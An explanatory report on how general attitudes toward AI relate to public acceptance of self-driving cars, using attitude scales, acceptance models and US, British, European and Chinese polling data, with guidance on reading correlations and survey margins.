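# How general attitudes toward AI shape public judgements of self-driving vehicles

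## What the surveys measure, and why a view of AI might carry over to cars

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the driver's work. The broader term, automated vehicle (AV), also covers shuttles, buses and trucks. The software uses artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise pedestrians, predict what other cars will do and choose a path, so AVs are one use of AI, alongside chatbots, medical diagnosis and face recognition. Researchers have mostly surveyed the public about AI and about self-driving cars in separate studies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes toward AI, of which 99 dealt with AI in general and 10 with autonomous vehicles. Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues, in *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, complain that research on the acceptance of automated vehicles seldom makes the connection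 to AI explicit.

Someone who is wary of AI may also distrust self-driving cars, or may never think of them as AI. If attitudes toward the two are closely linked, a scandal over chatbots could cause driverless taxi companies to lose passengers who have no complaint about the driving.

### AI in general, one system, technology in general

General AI orientation is a person's overall leaning for or against AI, rather than their view of any one use of it. *Attitudes Towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) presents a twelve-statement scale for measuring it, the ATTARI-12. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concern beliefs ("AI will make this world a better place"), some feelings ("I am afraid of AI") and some choices ("I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI"). Half are favourable and half unfavourable,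 so a respondent who agrees with everything scores in the middle. National polls, such as those of the Pew Research Center, often use a single question about excitement or concern.

Trust is narrower. It means willingness to rely on a particular car or company when doing so carries a risk. A survey could measure it by asking whether people agree that "I would trust a driverless taxi to take me home at night." Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025), in *A simple model for complex technology*, define trust in shared automated vehicles as the belief that the vehicles will behave benevolently, competently and predictably in traffic. Such trust may have little to do with software. Biały and colleagues point out that trust in a diagnostic AI can come from trust in the healthcare system around it. Similarly, trust in a regulator or carmaker could lead people to trust a self-driving car.

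Technological optimism is the belief that new technology in general makes life better. A typical item would be "New technology makes life easier for people like me", with no mention of AI. Someone can welcome heat pumps and vaccines and still dread AI, but the two attitudes are measured with similar items. Replacing "AI" with "technology" in the first ATTARI-12 statement turns it into an item about technological optimism.

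### Levels of automation, and where driverless cars run

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the human watches the road throughout. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, meaning the human remains responsible. At Level 3 the driver may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human to take over, because it brings itself to a safe state if nobody responds, but it works only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 5 car would work without those limits. Today's driverless cars, which carry passengers with no human driver, are at Level 4. A robotaxi is a driverless car that people hire by the ride.

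Many survey questions say only "self-driving car", so respondents may picture quite different machines. Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving, but it is driver assistance, because the driver must supervise it constantly (설, 2026, *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, in the Korean outlet iNews24).

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US robotaxi service. In September 2026, 설 reported that it provided more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 US cities. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, also gave 15 cities in November, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas, perhaps because an area can include more than one city. Much of this service is new. Waymo began carrying the public in Las Vegas only in September, according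 to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026), and opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

Waymo's expansion was set back when California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned it from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to Paoletto, three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and the department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Anyone who answered a survey that month may have had these stories in mind.

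The great majority of people who answer questions about driverless cars have still never sat in one. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) that driverless taxis pick up passengers in a demonstration zone in Beijing. A robotaxi developed by the Chinese company Pony.ai with Toyota began pilot operations in Guangzhou on 16 November, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026). Gasgoo also reported that Baidu, another Chinese operator, was already expanding a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi a year earlier. Europe is behind, with Waymo still lacking a permit for London in mid-September, and AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes a start with specialist drivers at the wheel.

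### What "acceptance" can mean

Biały and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean willingness to use AI. Studies of cars use the word more broadly. Here it means willingness to ride in, buy, use or share the road with AVs, and studies often also apply it to other judgements, such as whether AVs would be good for society. A further judgement, the AI driving evaluation, is whether AI would drive worse than, as well as or better than a human.

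Imagine Ana, a translator in Tampa who has lost work to AI and dislikes it. She thinks driverless cars would be good for society, because her father gave up his licence and now sits at home. She also says AI drives better than most people in Tampa. She would not feel comfortable riding in a driverless car, because an empty driver's seat unnerves her, but she intends to take one to the airport next month because no bus leaves early enough. As a cyclist, she hates sharing the road with them.

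Ana's answers are consistent, but a researcher who recorded only her view of whether AVs serve society's interest would classify her as an AI sceptic who favours AVs. One who recorded only her comfort would find that her attitudes to AI and AVs match. Two studies that measure "acceptance" differently can therefore find different links between it and AI orientation without either being wrong.

Most academic work on the subject starts from a model of why people take up new technology. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) explains the intention to use a product by its perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) renames these "performance expectancy" and "effort expectancy", and adds the opinions of friends and family and the availability of help and know-how. A later version, UTAUT2, includes enjoyment. None of the three includes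 trust, so researchers on AVs add it, and its measured effect varies. Nordhoff and colleagues applied an extended UTAUT2 to more than 9,000 car drivers in nine countries and found that usefulness was the strongest predictor of the intention to use a Level 3 car, while trust had only a small effect. Aasvik and colleagues, who studied shared vehicles, also found usefulness the strongest predictor. These models don't include general AI orientation as a separate factor. If it matters, it presumably works through usefulness or trust.

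### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Suppose 100 people all like AI more than the median person does. If AI orientation and comfort in a driverless car had a correlation of 0, about 50 of them would also be above the median in comfort. For bell-shaped data, that number would be about 60 at *r* = 0.3 and about 70 at *r* = 0.6. So even at 0.6, which psychologists call a large correlation, about 30 of the 100 would be less comfortable in a driverless car than the median person.

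Squaring the correlation between two measures gives their shared variance, the portion of people's differences on one that goes with their differences on the other. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent, and 0.6 to 36 per cent. Imprecise questions lower both figures. If the true correlation is 0.6 but the researcher measures comfort with one question, and half the variation in the answers is noise, the observed correlation drops to about 0.42.

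That is one reason to ask several questions. A factor loading, usually between 0 and 1, shows how strongly each question reflects the underlying attitude. In the first ATTARI-12 study, "When I think about AI, I have mostly positive feelings" had a loading of 0.88, and "I am afraid of AI" only 0.48. Squaring the loadings shows that the attitude accounts for about 77 per cent of the variation in answers to the first question and 23 per cent for the second. Fear of AI is therefore a rather poor measure of the general attitude, which matters when a poll asks only about worry. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because people respond differently to negative statements than to positive ones. Stein and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the variance the questions share to this tendency.

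Studies with several predictors usually report standardised coefficients. A standard deviation is the typical distance of people's scores from the average. A standardised coefficient of 0.20 means that someone one standard deviation higher in AI orientation scores, on average, 0.20 standard deviations higher on the outcome than someone with the same values on the other predictors. If comfort is measured from 0 to 10 and has a standard deviation of 2.5, the difference is half a point.

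Comparing people who are alike on all the other predictors can substantially change the estimated link between AI orientation and comfort with self-driving vehicles. Suppose AI orientation correlates at 0.40 with comfort, and technological optimism correlates at 0.50 with both. With the two predictors in one model, the standardized coefficient for AI orientation falls from 0.40 to 0.20, because half of the apparent link was overlap with optimism.

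Researchers also look for mediation, in which one variable is related to another through a third. For example, people who like AI trust the car more, and people who trust the car intend to use it. When all the answers come from a single day, the same data would also fit the reverse order, so researchers choose the order based on their theory.

The results also depend on who answered. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the whole population, so chance error is predictable. With 1,000 respondents, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and recruiting more of them does not remove the bias. The first ATTARI-12 study recruited 601 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 490 after checks for carelessness. People who earn money through a website are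 unlikely to be typical in their views of technology, so their average is a poor guide to the national average. The correlations among their answers are usually more reliable, but they can still mislead if nearly everyone in the sample is at ease with technology, because their answers then vary less.

### General attitudes and specific judgements

Research from the 1970s gives a reason to expect only a moderate link between general attitudes toward AI and judgements of self-driving cars. In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed research on attitudes and behaviour and concluded that an attitude predicts an act well when both concern the same action, target, context and time, so a broad attitude predicts one specific act badly. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard gave the standard demonstration in 1979. They measured women's attitudes and then their use of the contraceptive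 pill over two years. Use correlated at 0.08 with attitude toward birth control in general, 0.32 with attitude toward the pill, and 0.57 with attitude toward using the pill in the next two years.

Ajzen and Fishbein wrote about behaviour, and a judgement of driverless cars is itself an attitude, so their principle applies only loosely here. Still, "AI" is broader than "riding in a robotaxi across town tonight", much as "birth control" was broader than taking the pill. The principle also helps explain the success of the acceptance models, whose predictors are beliefs about the specific vehicle being judged. Aasvik and colleagues report that UTAUT models typically account for 50 to 70 per cent of the variance in intention to use, and that one version for automated shuttles accounts for more than 90 per cent. A measure of AI orientation is much less specific, so explaining 10 per cent would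 not be a failure.

The ATTARI-12 research offers its closest comparison to cars in its results on voice assistants and robots. Among the 490 volunteers, general attitude to AI correlated at 0.60 with attitude to voice assistants such as Alexa and at 0.68 with attitude to robots. These correlations are high for a general attitude, but they probably overstate how strongly it would correlate with attitude to self-driving cars. Respondents answered everything within about five minutes, the questions were about liking rather than willingness to ride in a vehicle, and a voice assistant that works badly does not injure anyone, as a car can.

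### Three explanations of a link

If a survey finds that people who favour AI also favour driverless cars, one explanation is *substitution*. Most people know little about how these cars perform, so they rely on their feelings about AI when they answer. Aasvik and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that limited experience may keep people's perceptions of AVs simple and general. If so, experience with the cars should weaken the link between the two attitudes. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Trust in automated vehicles* that experience is vital for adjusting trust to what a system can do, and that the range of situations a person has encountered matters as well as the distance travelled.

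In *spillover*, the influence runs the other way, and people build their general view of AI from the particular products they encounter. Biały and colleagues argue that public perception of AI forms at least partly this way. A San Franciscan who passes twenty robotaxis on the way to work may well think of them when a pollster asks about AI.

Attitudes toward AI and self-driving cars could have a *shared cause*, without either influencing the other. Technological optimism, fear of risk or distrust of institutions could shape both. The third ATTARI-12 study, with 298 US volunteers, offers some support. People prone to believe in conspiracies were more negative about AI (standardised coefficient −0.22) and agreeable people were more positive (0.27). But neuroticism, the trait in the study closest to general fearfulness, did not predict attitudes toward AI, and all eleven predictors together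 explained 14 per cent of the variance. They did not include technological optimism, the most obvious candidate.

The first study also found a correlation of 0.44 between views of voice assistants and views of robots. If a general attitude toward AI were all that those views had in common, the correlation should be about 0.60 × 0.68, or 0.41. Very little besides the attitude that the scale measures therefore seems to connect them. These data cannot show whether that attitude is specific to AI or is a general optimism about technology.

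The explanations do make different predictions:

| | Link among people who have ridden in a driverless car | Link once technological optimism and fear of risk are in the model | Experiment that changes people's view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Weaker than among people who have not | Mostly survives | View of cars changes too, above all among people who know little about them |
| Spillover | Stronger, since riders have more to generalise from | Mostly survives | View of cars stays put; a ride or a crash report changes the view of AI |
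| Shared cause | About the same | Shrinks toward zero | View of cars stays put |

Each of these tests has a weakness. People who choose to ride in a self-driving car probably liked AI already, so comparing riders with non-riders mixes the effect of the ride with the reasons for taking it. Randomly assigning rides would fix that. If optimism is measured poorly, adjusting for it would leave part of the link between views of AI and views of self-driving cars, even if optimism fully explained that link. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which view changed first, but something else may have changed both.

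Experiments are the cleanest test, but a null result is hard to interpret. Aasvik and colleagues gave 1,250 respondents different combinations of information meant to raise their trust, their sense of the vehicles' usefulness and their comfort with sharing a ride, and found no significant effect. They concluded that shifting acceptance would take something stronger. If a few paragraphs about the vehicle cannot change people's opinion of it, then the failure of a few paragraphs about AI to do so is only weak evidence against substitution.

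The explanations can also all be true, for different people or at different times. Substitution should matter most in places where nobody has seen a robotaxi, while spillover is more likely in Phoenix or Guangzhou, where robotaxis operate.

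## National polls on AI and driverless cars, over time and across countries

If people's views of AI strongly shape their views of driverless cars, resistance to the cars should be higher in years and countries with more people worried about AI. National polls allow a rough check of this. Many have better samples than the academic studies, but pollsters usually publish the results for each question separately. Both national figures can rise even if the people who become more worried about AI are not those who become more resistant to driverless cars.

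### American opinion since 2017

The most useful US series of polls on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023, and later polls found 51, 50 and, in June 2026, 52 per cent. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 per cent in 2021 to 9 per cent in 2026.

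Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. Its latest survey, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The jump in 2023 is far too large to be due to chance, but the small changes since then could easily be.

Pew's question treats excitement and concern as opposites, so it cannot distinguish people who feel both strongly from people who hardly care. Both groups fall in the middle category, which held 37 per cent of Americans in June 2026. The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and concern separately in its 32-country AI Monitor. In the New Zealand edition, *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52 per cent) and also the most likely to be excited (56 per cent).

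Pew has also asked about driverless cars three times, but the answers don't form a series. In May 2017, 56 per cent of Americans said they would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. In November 2021, 63 per cent said so, according to Pew's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*. In the same survey, 44 per cent thought widespread use of the cars would be a bad idea for society, 26 per cent thought it a good idea and 29 per cent were not sure. According to Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71 per cent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43 per cent who chose "not at all". Another 16 per cent would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 per cent extremely or very comfortable.

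The rise from 56% in 2017 to 63% in 2021 and 71% in 2026 doesn't establish that the public turned against driverless cars as it turned against AI, because the poll questions differed. Pew Research Center changed its wording between 2017 and 2021 and warns against comparing those figures directly. The 2026 question differed even more, since it was about whether people would be comfortable in a driverless car, not whether they wanted to ride in one. Someone can be uncomfortable with the idea and still plan to ride, as Ana, the translator in Tampa, does.

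Another poll from 2026 suggests the opposite trend. In *Driverless Cars* (2026), the British polling company YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens in May whether they would want to ride in a driverless car if they had the opportunity, which is close to Pew's 2021 wording, and 55 per cent said they probably or definitely would not. Neither comparison with Pew's 2021 figure of 63 per cent is sound, whether it shows resistance falling to 55 per cent on this question or rising to 71 per cent on the other. YouGov offered a "not sure" option, which 10 per cent chose, and it surveyed members of a volunteer panel, not a probability sample. The same respondents also gave less favourable answers to other questions, with 61 per cent saying they would feel unsafe as a passenger and 69 per cent saying they were worried about the use of driverless cars.

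### Two series that repeat their questions

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, would be afraid to, or are unsure. The share who were afraid was 54 per cent in 2021 and 55 per cent in 2022, rose to 68 per cent in 2023, then fell to 66 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2025.

Over those five years, AAA's figures and Pew's figures for AI concern correlate at about 0.95. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the jump in both series between 2022 and 2023, so it is weaker evidence of a link than its size suggests. Any two series that each jumped once in the same year would correlate about as strongly, even if their subjects were unrelated.

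The exact survey dates also weaken the apparent link between the two trends. In mid-December 2022, Pew found that 38 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. AAA interviewed drivers the following month and found that fear of self-driving cars had already jumped. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November, so a sudden change in views of AI could in principle have spread to cars within weeks. AAA's simpler explanation, which does not depend on views of AI, was well-publicised crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver assistance.

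YouGov's series is shorter but more recent. Its September 2025 poll of 1,164 citizens, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), shares many questions with the one from May 2026:

| US adult citizens, per cent | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars | 25 | 32 |
| Worried about the use of driverless cars | 75 | 69 |
| Would feel safe as a passenger in one | 25 | 29 |
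| Expect widespread use to increase deaths and injuries | 42 | 34 |
| Expect widespread use to decrease deaths and injuries | 16 | 21 |
| Expect a positive effect on road safety | 19 | 28 |
| Support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 24 | 31 |
| Expect a negative effect on the job market | 43 | 43 |

Each poll has a margin of error of just under four points, so a change between them has to exceed about five and a half points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The changes in enthusiasm, worry, support for local taxis and expected harm are all larger than that, but the rise in feeling safe as a passenger is not. Roughly the same panel bias should affect both polls, so the changes are more trustworthy than the levels. The changes also seem to be recent, since YouGov found 26 per cent enthusiastic in March 2025, almost the same as in September.

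Americans therefore warmed to driverless cars somewhat during a year in which their concern about AI held steady or rose slightly. This is consistent with Pew's 71 per cent, because Pew polled only once and so didn't measure change. YouGov also found most people wary in May 2026. All these polls were taken before California banned Waymo from freeways in November, which may have undone some of the change.

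Riding in driverless cars can explain very little of the warming in attitudes, because the share of YouGov's respondents who had done so rose only from 3 to 4 per cent. But the share who believed that driverless taxis operated in their own city or town rose from 12 to 19 per cent. People may have become used to seeing the cars, or to hearing about them from neighbours.

The regional figures fit that idea, although most regions had only 200 to 300 respondents. In the West, where Waymo has operated longest, the share who were very worried fell from 34 to 22 per cent, while in the Northeast it rose from 30 to 44 per cent. Both changes are barely larger than chance would normally produce, and comparing enough subgroups will turn up a few changes like these. If they are real, a national mood about AI cannot explain them, because the two regions moved in opposite directions.

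This evidence counts slightly against substitution, the explanation that people who know little about the cars fall back on their feelings about AI. It doesn't rule substitution out, because people could have relied on those feelings in 2023 and then relied on them less as they learned more about the cars. The evidence also doesn't support spillover, in which views of the cars feed into views of AI, because Americans grew fonder of driverless cars without growing fonder of AI. Robotaxis may be too small a part of most people's experience of AI to change their view of it.

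### Young Americans worry about AI and like the cars

Age groups provide a sharper test than national totals of whether attitudes toward AI shape attitudes toward driverless cars. The pattern in 2021 was consistent with such an effect. According to Pew Research Center, 31 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults were also more willing to ride in a driverless car, with 47 per cent of those under 50 wanting to, compared with 25 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Pew's *Older Americans more wary than younger adults about prospect of driverless cars*, which draws on the same survey of 10,260 adults, reports similar gaps on whether the cars would be bad for society and on sharing the road with them.

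Since then, young adults have become about as worried about AI as older adults. In June 2026, 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about it, up from 47 per cent a year earlier. The figure for people aged 65 and over was 59 per cent, which Pew treats as roughly level with the under-30s.

Young people are still more enthusiastic about driverless cars than older people. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 47 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 were enthusiastic, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 65 and over. This 31-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Enthusiasm among the young had been 37 per cent the previous September, so it seems to have risen along with their concern about AI. However, each poll included fewer than 300 young people, so the ten-point rise could be due to chance.

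Young Americans are more open to driverless cars, but evidently not because they are calmer about AI. One reason they can worry about AI and still accept driverless cars is that their worries have little to do with driving. Pew Research Center reports that 73 per cent of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024, and that they largely expect it to make creativity and human connection harder to find.

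AI worry could still matter to what a particular young person thinks of the cars. Suppose that 40 per cent of under-30s who worry about AI are enthusiastic about driverless cars, compared with 56 per cent of those who don't, and that the figures for people aged 65 and over are 12 and 22 per cent. Given how many people in each group worry about AI, these invented figures produce almost exactly the real levels of enthusiasm, 47 per cent among the young and 16 per cent among the old. In this example AI worry goes with less enthusiasm in both age groups, even though the groups worry about AI to nearly the same degree and differ greatly over cars.

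### Comparing countries

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, covered Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Britons were the most wary. *The Verdict Is In* (Agent009, 2026), a post on a car-news site, reports that 73 per cent of Britons were uncomfortable about driverless cars being allowed on UK roads, and that unease prevailed in nearly all the other countries. Singapore was the exception, with 43 per cent of people positive.

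Two earlier YouGov polls with matching questions also showed Britons to be slightly warier than Americans. In August 2025, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 53 per cent would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. The British figures in October were 79 and 59 per cent. If price and convenience were the same, 78 per cent of Americans and 85 per cent of Britons would choose a taxi with a human driver.

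This ranking matches worry about AI in some polls but not in others. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 per cent of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50 per cent across 32 countries, and only 29 per cent said such products excited them. Britons are therefore unusually nervous about both AI and driverless cars, as one would expect if the two were linked.

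Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compares nationally representative samples from 25 countries. The United States and Italy had the highest shares of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI, at about half. The share was lower in Britain and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent. Americans are therefore more worried than Britons about AI on Pew's measure, but less worried about driverless cars on YouGov's measures.

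Italy fits even less well. In 2021, the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll asked people in 121 countries whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car. In every country more people said no than yes, but the poll's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports that 43 per cent of Italians said they would feel safe, a share exceeded only in Denmark, the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan. Italians may have changed their minds about the cars in the four years before Pew's survey. Alternatively, self-driving cars may never have troubled them much, and their concern may be about other things AI does.

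More recent figures come from Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 23,722 people in 31 countries in late 2025. On average, 36 per cent said they would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36 per cent said they would not. The difference between these figures and the World Risk Poll's "nearly two thirds" does not show that people have become less worried, because the surveys are not directly comparable. In the Ipsos survey, 28 per cent of people took neither side, and many of them might have said "no" if they had to choose. Ipsos also interviewed only adults under 75 who were online, in far fewer countries than the World Risk Poll.

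Europeans and North Americans were more likely than others to feel unsafe. VanNieuwkuyk, who writes for Ipsos, sees distrust of AI as the obstacle. VanNieuwkuyk's *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You* calls self-driving cars the "ultimate leap of faith" in AI.

But the same mobility survey gives a reason to doubt that AI explains the differences between these regions. Ipsos also asked whether driving an electric car appealed to people. On average 47 per cent said it did, compared with 35 per cent in North America, 38 per cent in Europe and 67 per cent in China. An electric car needs no AI and has a human driver, yet the regional pattern is much the same. A general openness to new technology could produce both patterns, which is the shared-cause explanation. So could differences in how people answer surveys, since respondents in some countries agree more readily with any statement they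 are shown.

A perfect match between countries would not show that attitudes toward AI shape judgements of driverless cars either. With only eight countries, two unrelated rankings will often look related, so a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to pass the usual test for statistical significance. Even a real pattern between countries may not hold among the people within them.

The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950 that a correlation across places may not hold among individuals. Using the 1930 US census, he found that states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates (a correlation of −0.53), yet individual immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than native-born people (0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population read well. Similarly, a country's public could be wary of both AI and driverless cars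 because its newspapers are hostile to technology companies, or because it has good trains and people see little need for robotaxis. Britons who dislike AI might still be no warier of the cars than other Britons.

To find out, researchers need both answers from the same person, and Pew has collected them. Its February 2026 survey asked the same 5,119 adults about AI's effects on society and about riding in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and Bishop's figures on comfort both draw on this survey, but Bishop's article reports only the answers about cars.

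### Unease without opposition in London

YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, but that they also tend to believe these cars will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers.

Unease about driverless cars also doesn't always amount to opposition. YouGov questioned 1,053 Londoners in June 2026 for the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's regional government. In GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 42 per cent opposed the use of robotaxis in London and 29 per cent supported it. The share who said they would be likely to use one was also 29 per cent, presumably including many of the same people. So opponents were a minority, even though most Londoners are uneasy. Much of the gap between London's 42 per cent and Britain's 73 per cent comes from asking about opposition in one poll and discomfort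 in the other. London may still be more welcoming than the rest of the country, since support was higher in inner London than in outer London.

Americans are less hopeful than Londoners about the future of driverless cars, but they too view the cars' future more favourably than their present. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 65 per cent thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7 per cent thought the reverse. Asked about 50 years from now, 34 per cent chose the car driven by a person and 30 per cent chose the driverless car. For many people, then, distrust of driverless cars is a judgement about how well the cars drive now.

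### Objections that have nothing to do with driving

Some objections to driverless cars are economic and would remain even if everyone agreed that the cars drove perfectly. In Pew's 2021 survey, 83 per cent of Americans expected that many people who drive for a living would lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread. Forty-six per cent thought the cars would widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes, 8 per cent thought they would narrow it, and 46 per cent expected no change.

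In an analysis published in 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego used the answers of 4,631 respondents to this survey to study worries about job losses and inequality. Both worries give people a reason to oppose AVs even if they trust the software to drive well. A taxi driver who expects to lose work to robotaxis, for example, has more to fear if the robotaxis are good drivers.

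Many people are confident in driverless cars' safety but worry about their economic effects. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 39 per cent of Americans expected the cars to reduce the number of people killed or injured on the roads, and 83 per cent expected job losses, so at least 22 per cent must have expected both.

Expectations of job losses can explain little of the difference between supporters and opponents of driverless cars, because nearly everyone held them. At most 17 per cent of adults did not expect drivers to lose their jobs, yet 26 per cent considered driverless cars a good idea for society, so at least a third of supporters must have expected the losses. How much people mind the losses probably matters more, and their views on inequality, on which opinion was split, may also matter more. Expectations of job losses do not explain the age gap either, because Pew Research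 Center found no significant difference between older and younger adults on that question.

The San Diego analysis also relies on answers from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, when hardly anyone had seen a robotaxi. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs has since risen, from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. Worry about jobs could now link attitudes to AI and to driverless cars more strongly than it did in 2021, because someone who believes that AI is destroying jobs may see a driverless taxi as a particularly visible example. Fear for people's livelihoods would then be a cause of both opinions.

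So far, YouGov's polls do not show growing worry about driving jobs. In both September 2025 and May 2026, 43 per cent of Americans expected driverless cars to be bad for the job market, while the share expecting a positive effect on road safety rose by nine points between the two polls.

How important jobs seem compared with safety depends on the form of the question. When YouGov let Americans select any number of disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59 per cent chose job losses for human drivers, which tied with technical malfunctions as the most common answer. Londoners in the GLA poll could choose only three concerns, and 25 per cent picked job losses. That placed job losses sixth, behind the vehicles' response to unexpected situations (48 per cent), the risk of collisions (41 per cent), system failure (39 per cent), and the absence of a human driver and the newness of the technology (28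 per cent each). Many people seem to care about drivers' jobs without ranking them among their top three worries. However, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses were what Britons feared most in YouGov's eight-country study, so the polls do not establish a clear order.

A good safety record could eventually help companies such as Waymo reassure people about collisions and system failures. It would not reassure those who object on behalf of taxi drivers, and it might strengthen their objections by helping robotaxis spread.

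## AI attitude scales and willingness to use a self-driving car in Germany and China

Psychologists who design attitude scales, unlike most pollsters, have a reason to compare each person's answers about AI with their answers about self-driving cars. A scale that measures attitudes toward AI should predict what people think of particular AI products. Sindermann, Sha and colleagues tested their scale this way in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, using 461 people in Germany and 413 in China, about nine in ten of them students. The study was published in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

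### Five statements and five products

On the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale, people rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Two statements form the Acceptance subscale: "I trust artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind". The other three form the Fear subscale: "I fear artificial intelligence", "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" and "Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses".

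Respondents also saw a picture and a short description of five products: a self-driving car, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, a small humanoid robot called Pepper that greets visitors in companies, and Erica, an android that looks like a woman and holds conversations. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted each product and how willing they were to use it. Sindermann and colleagues reported only the correlations with willingness, since the word "trust" already appears in the Acceptance subscale and could have inflated the result. The correlations, adjusted for age, were as follows:

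| Willingness to use | Acceptance, Germany | Acceptance, China | Fear, Germany | Fear, China | Had used it (Germany, China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 3%, 4% |
| Siri | 0.31 | 0.35 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 26%, 65% |
| Alexa | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 3%, 3% |
| Pepper | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.13 | −0.23 | under 1%, 2% |
| Erica | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.18 | −0.15 | not available |

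In Germany, Acceptance accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in willingness to use a self-driving car. Of 100 people with above-median Acceptance, about 66 would also be more willing than the median person to use the car. Fear accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in Germany and 4 per cent in China.

The link with Acceptance was stronger for cars than for most of the other products, although in China it was just as strong for Alexa. This may seem surprising, since a car that misjudges a junction can kill, while a voice assistant that mishears a request does little harm. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Many respondents had talked to Siri and could judge it from experience, but nearly everyone had to imagine the car, and substitution predicts a stronger link with general attitudes when people lack experience of a product.

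Pepper doesn't fit so well, because hardly anyone had met the robot, yet its correlation in Germany was midway between Siri's and the car's. Willingness to use Siri also depends on owning an Apple device, which has little to do with AI. The robots were so unpopular in Germany (an average willingness of 2.3 for Pepper and 1.3 for Erica) that many answers must have been close to zero, leaving less variation for any attitude to predict. Germans were most willing to use the self-driving car, which averaged 5.4.

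### German men, and a survey that never mentioned AI

Acceptance correlated with willingness to use the car at 0.47 among German women but only 0.27 among German men. In China the correlations were 0.47 for women and 0.45 for men. The German difference is statistically significant, but it may well be due to chance, because Sindermann and colleagues compared men and women on ten correlations in Germany alone and their sample included only 116 German men. If the difference is real, perhaps young German men think of a self-driving car mainly as a car, so their answer depends on how they feel about driving.

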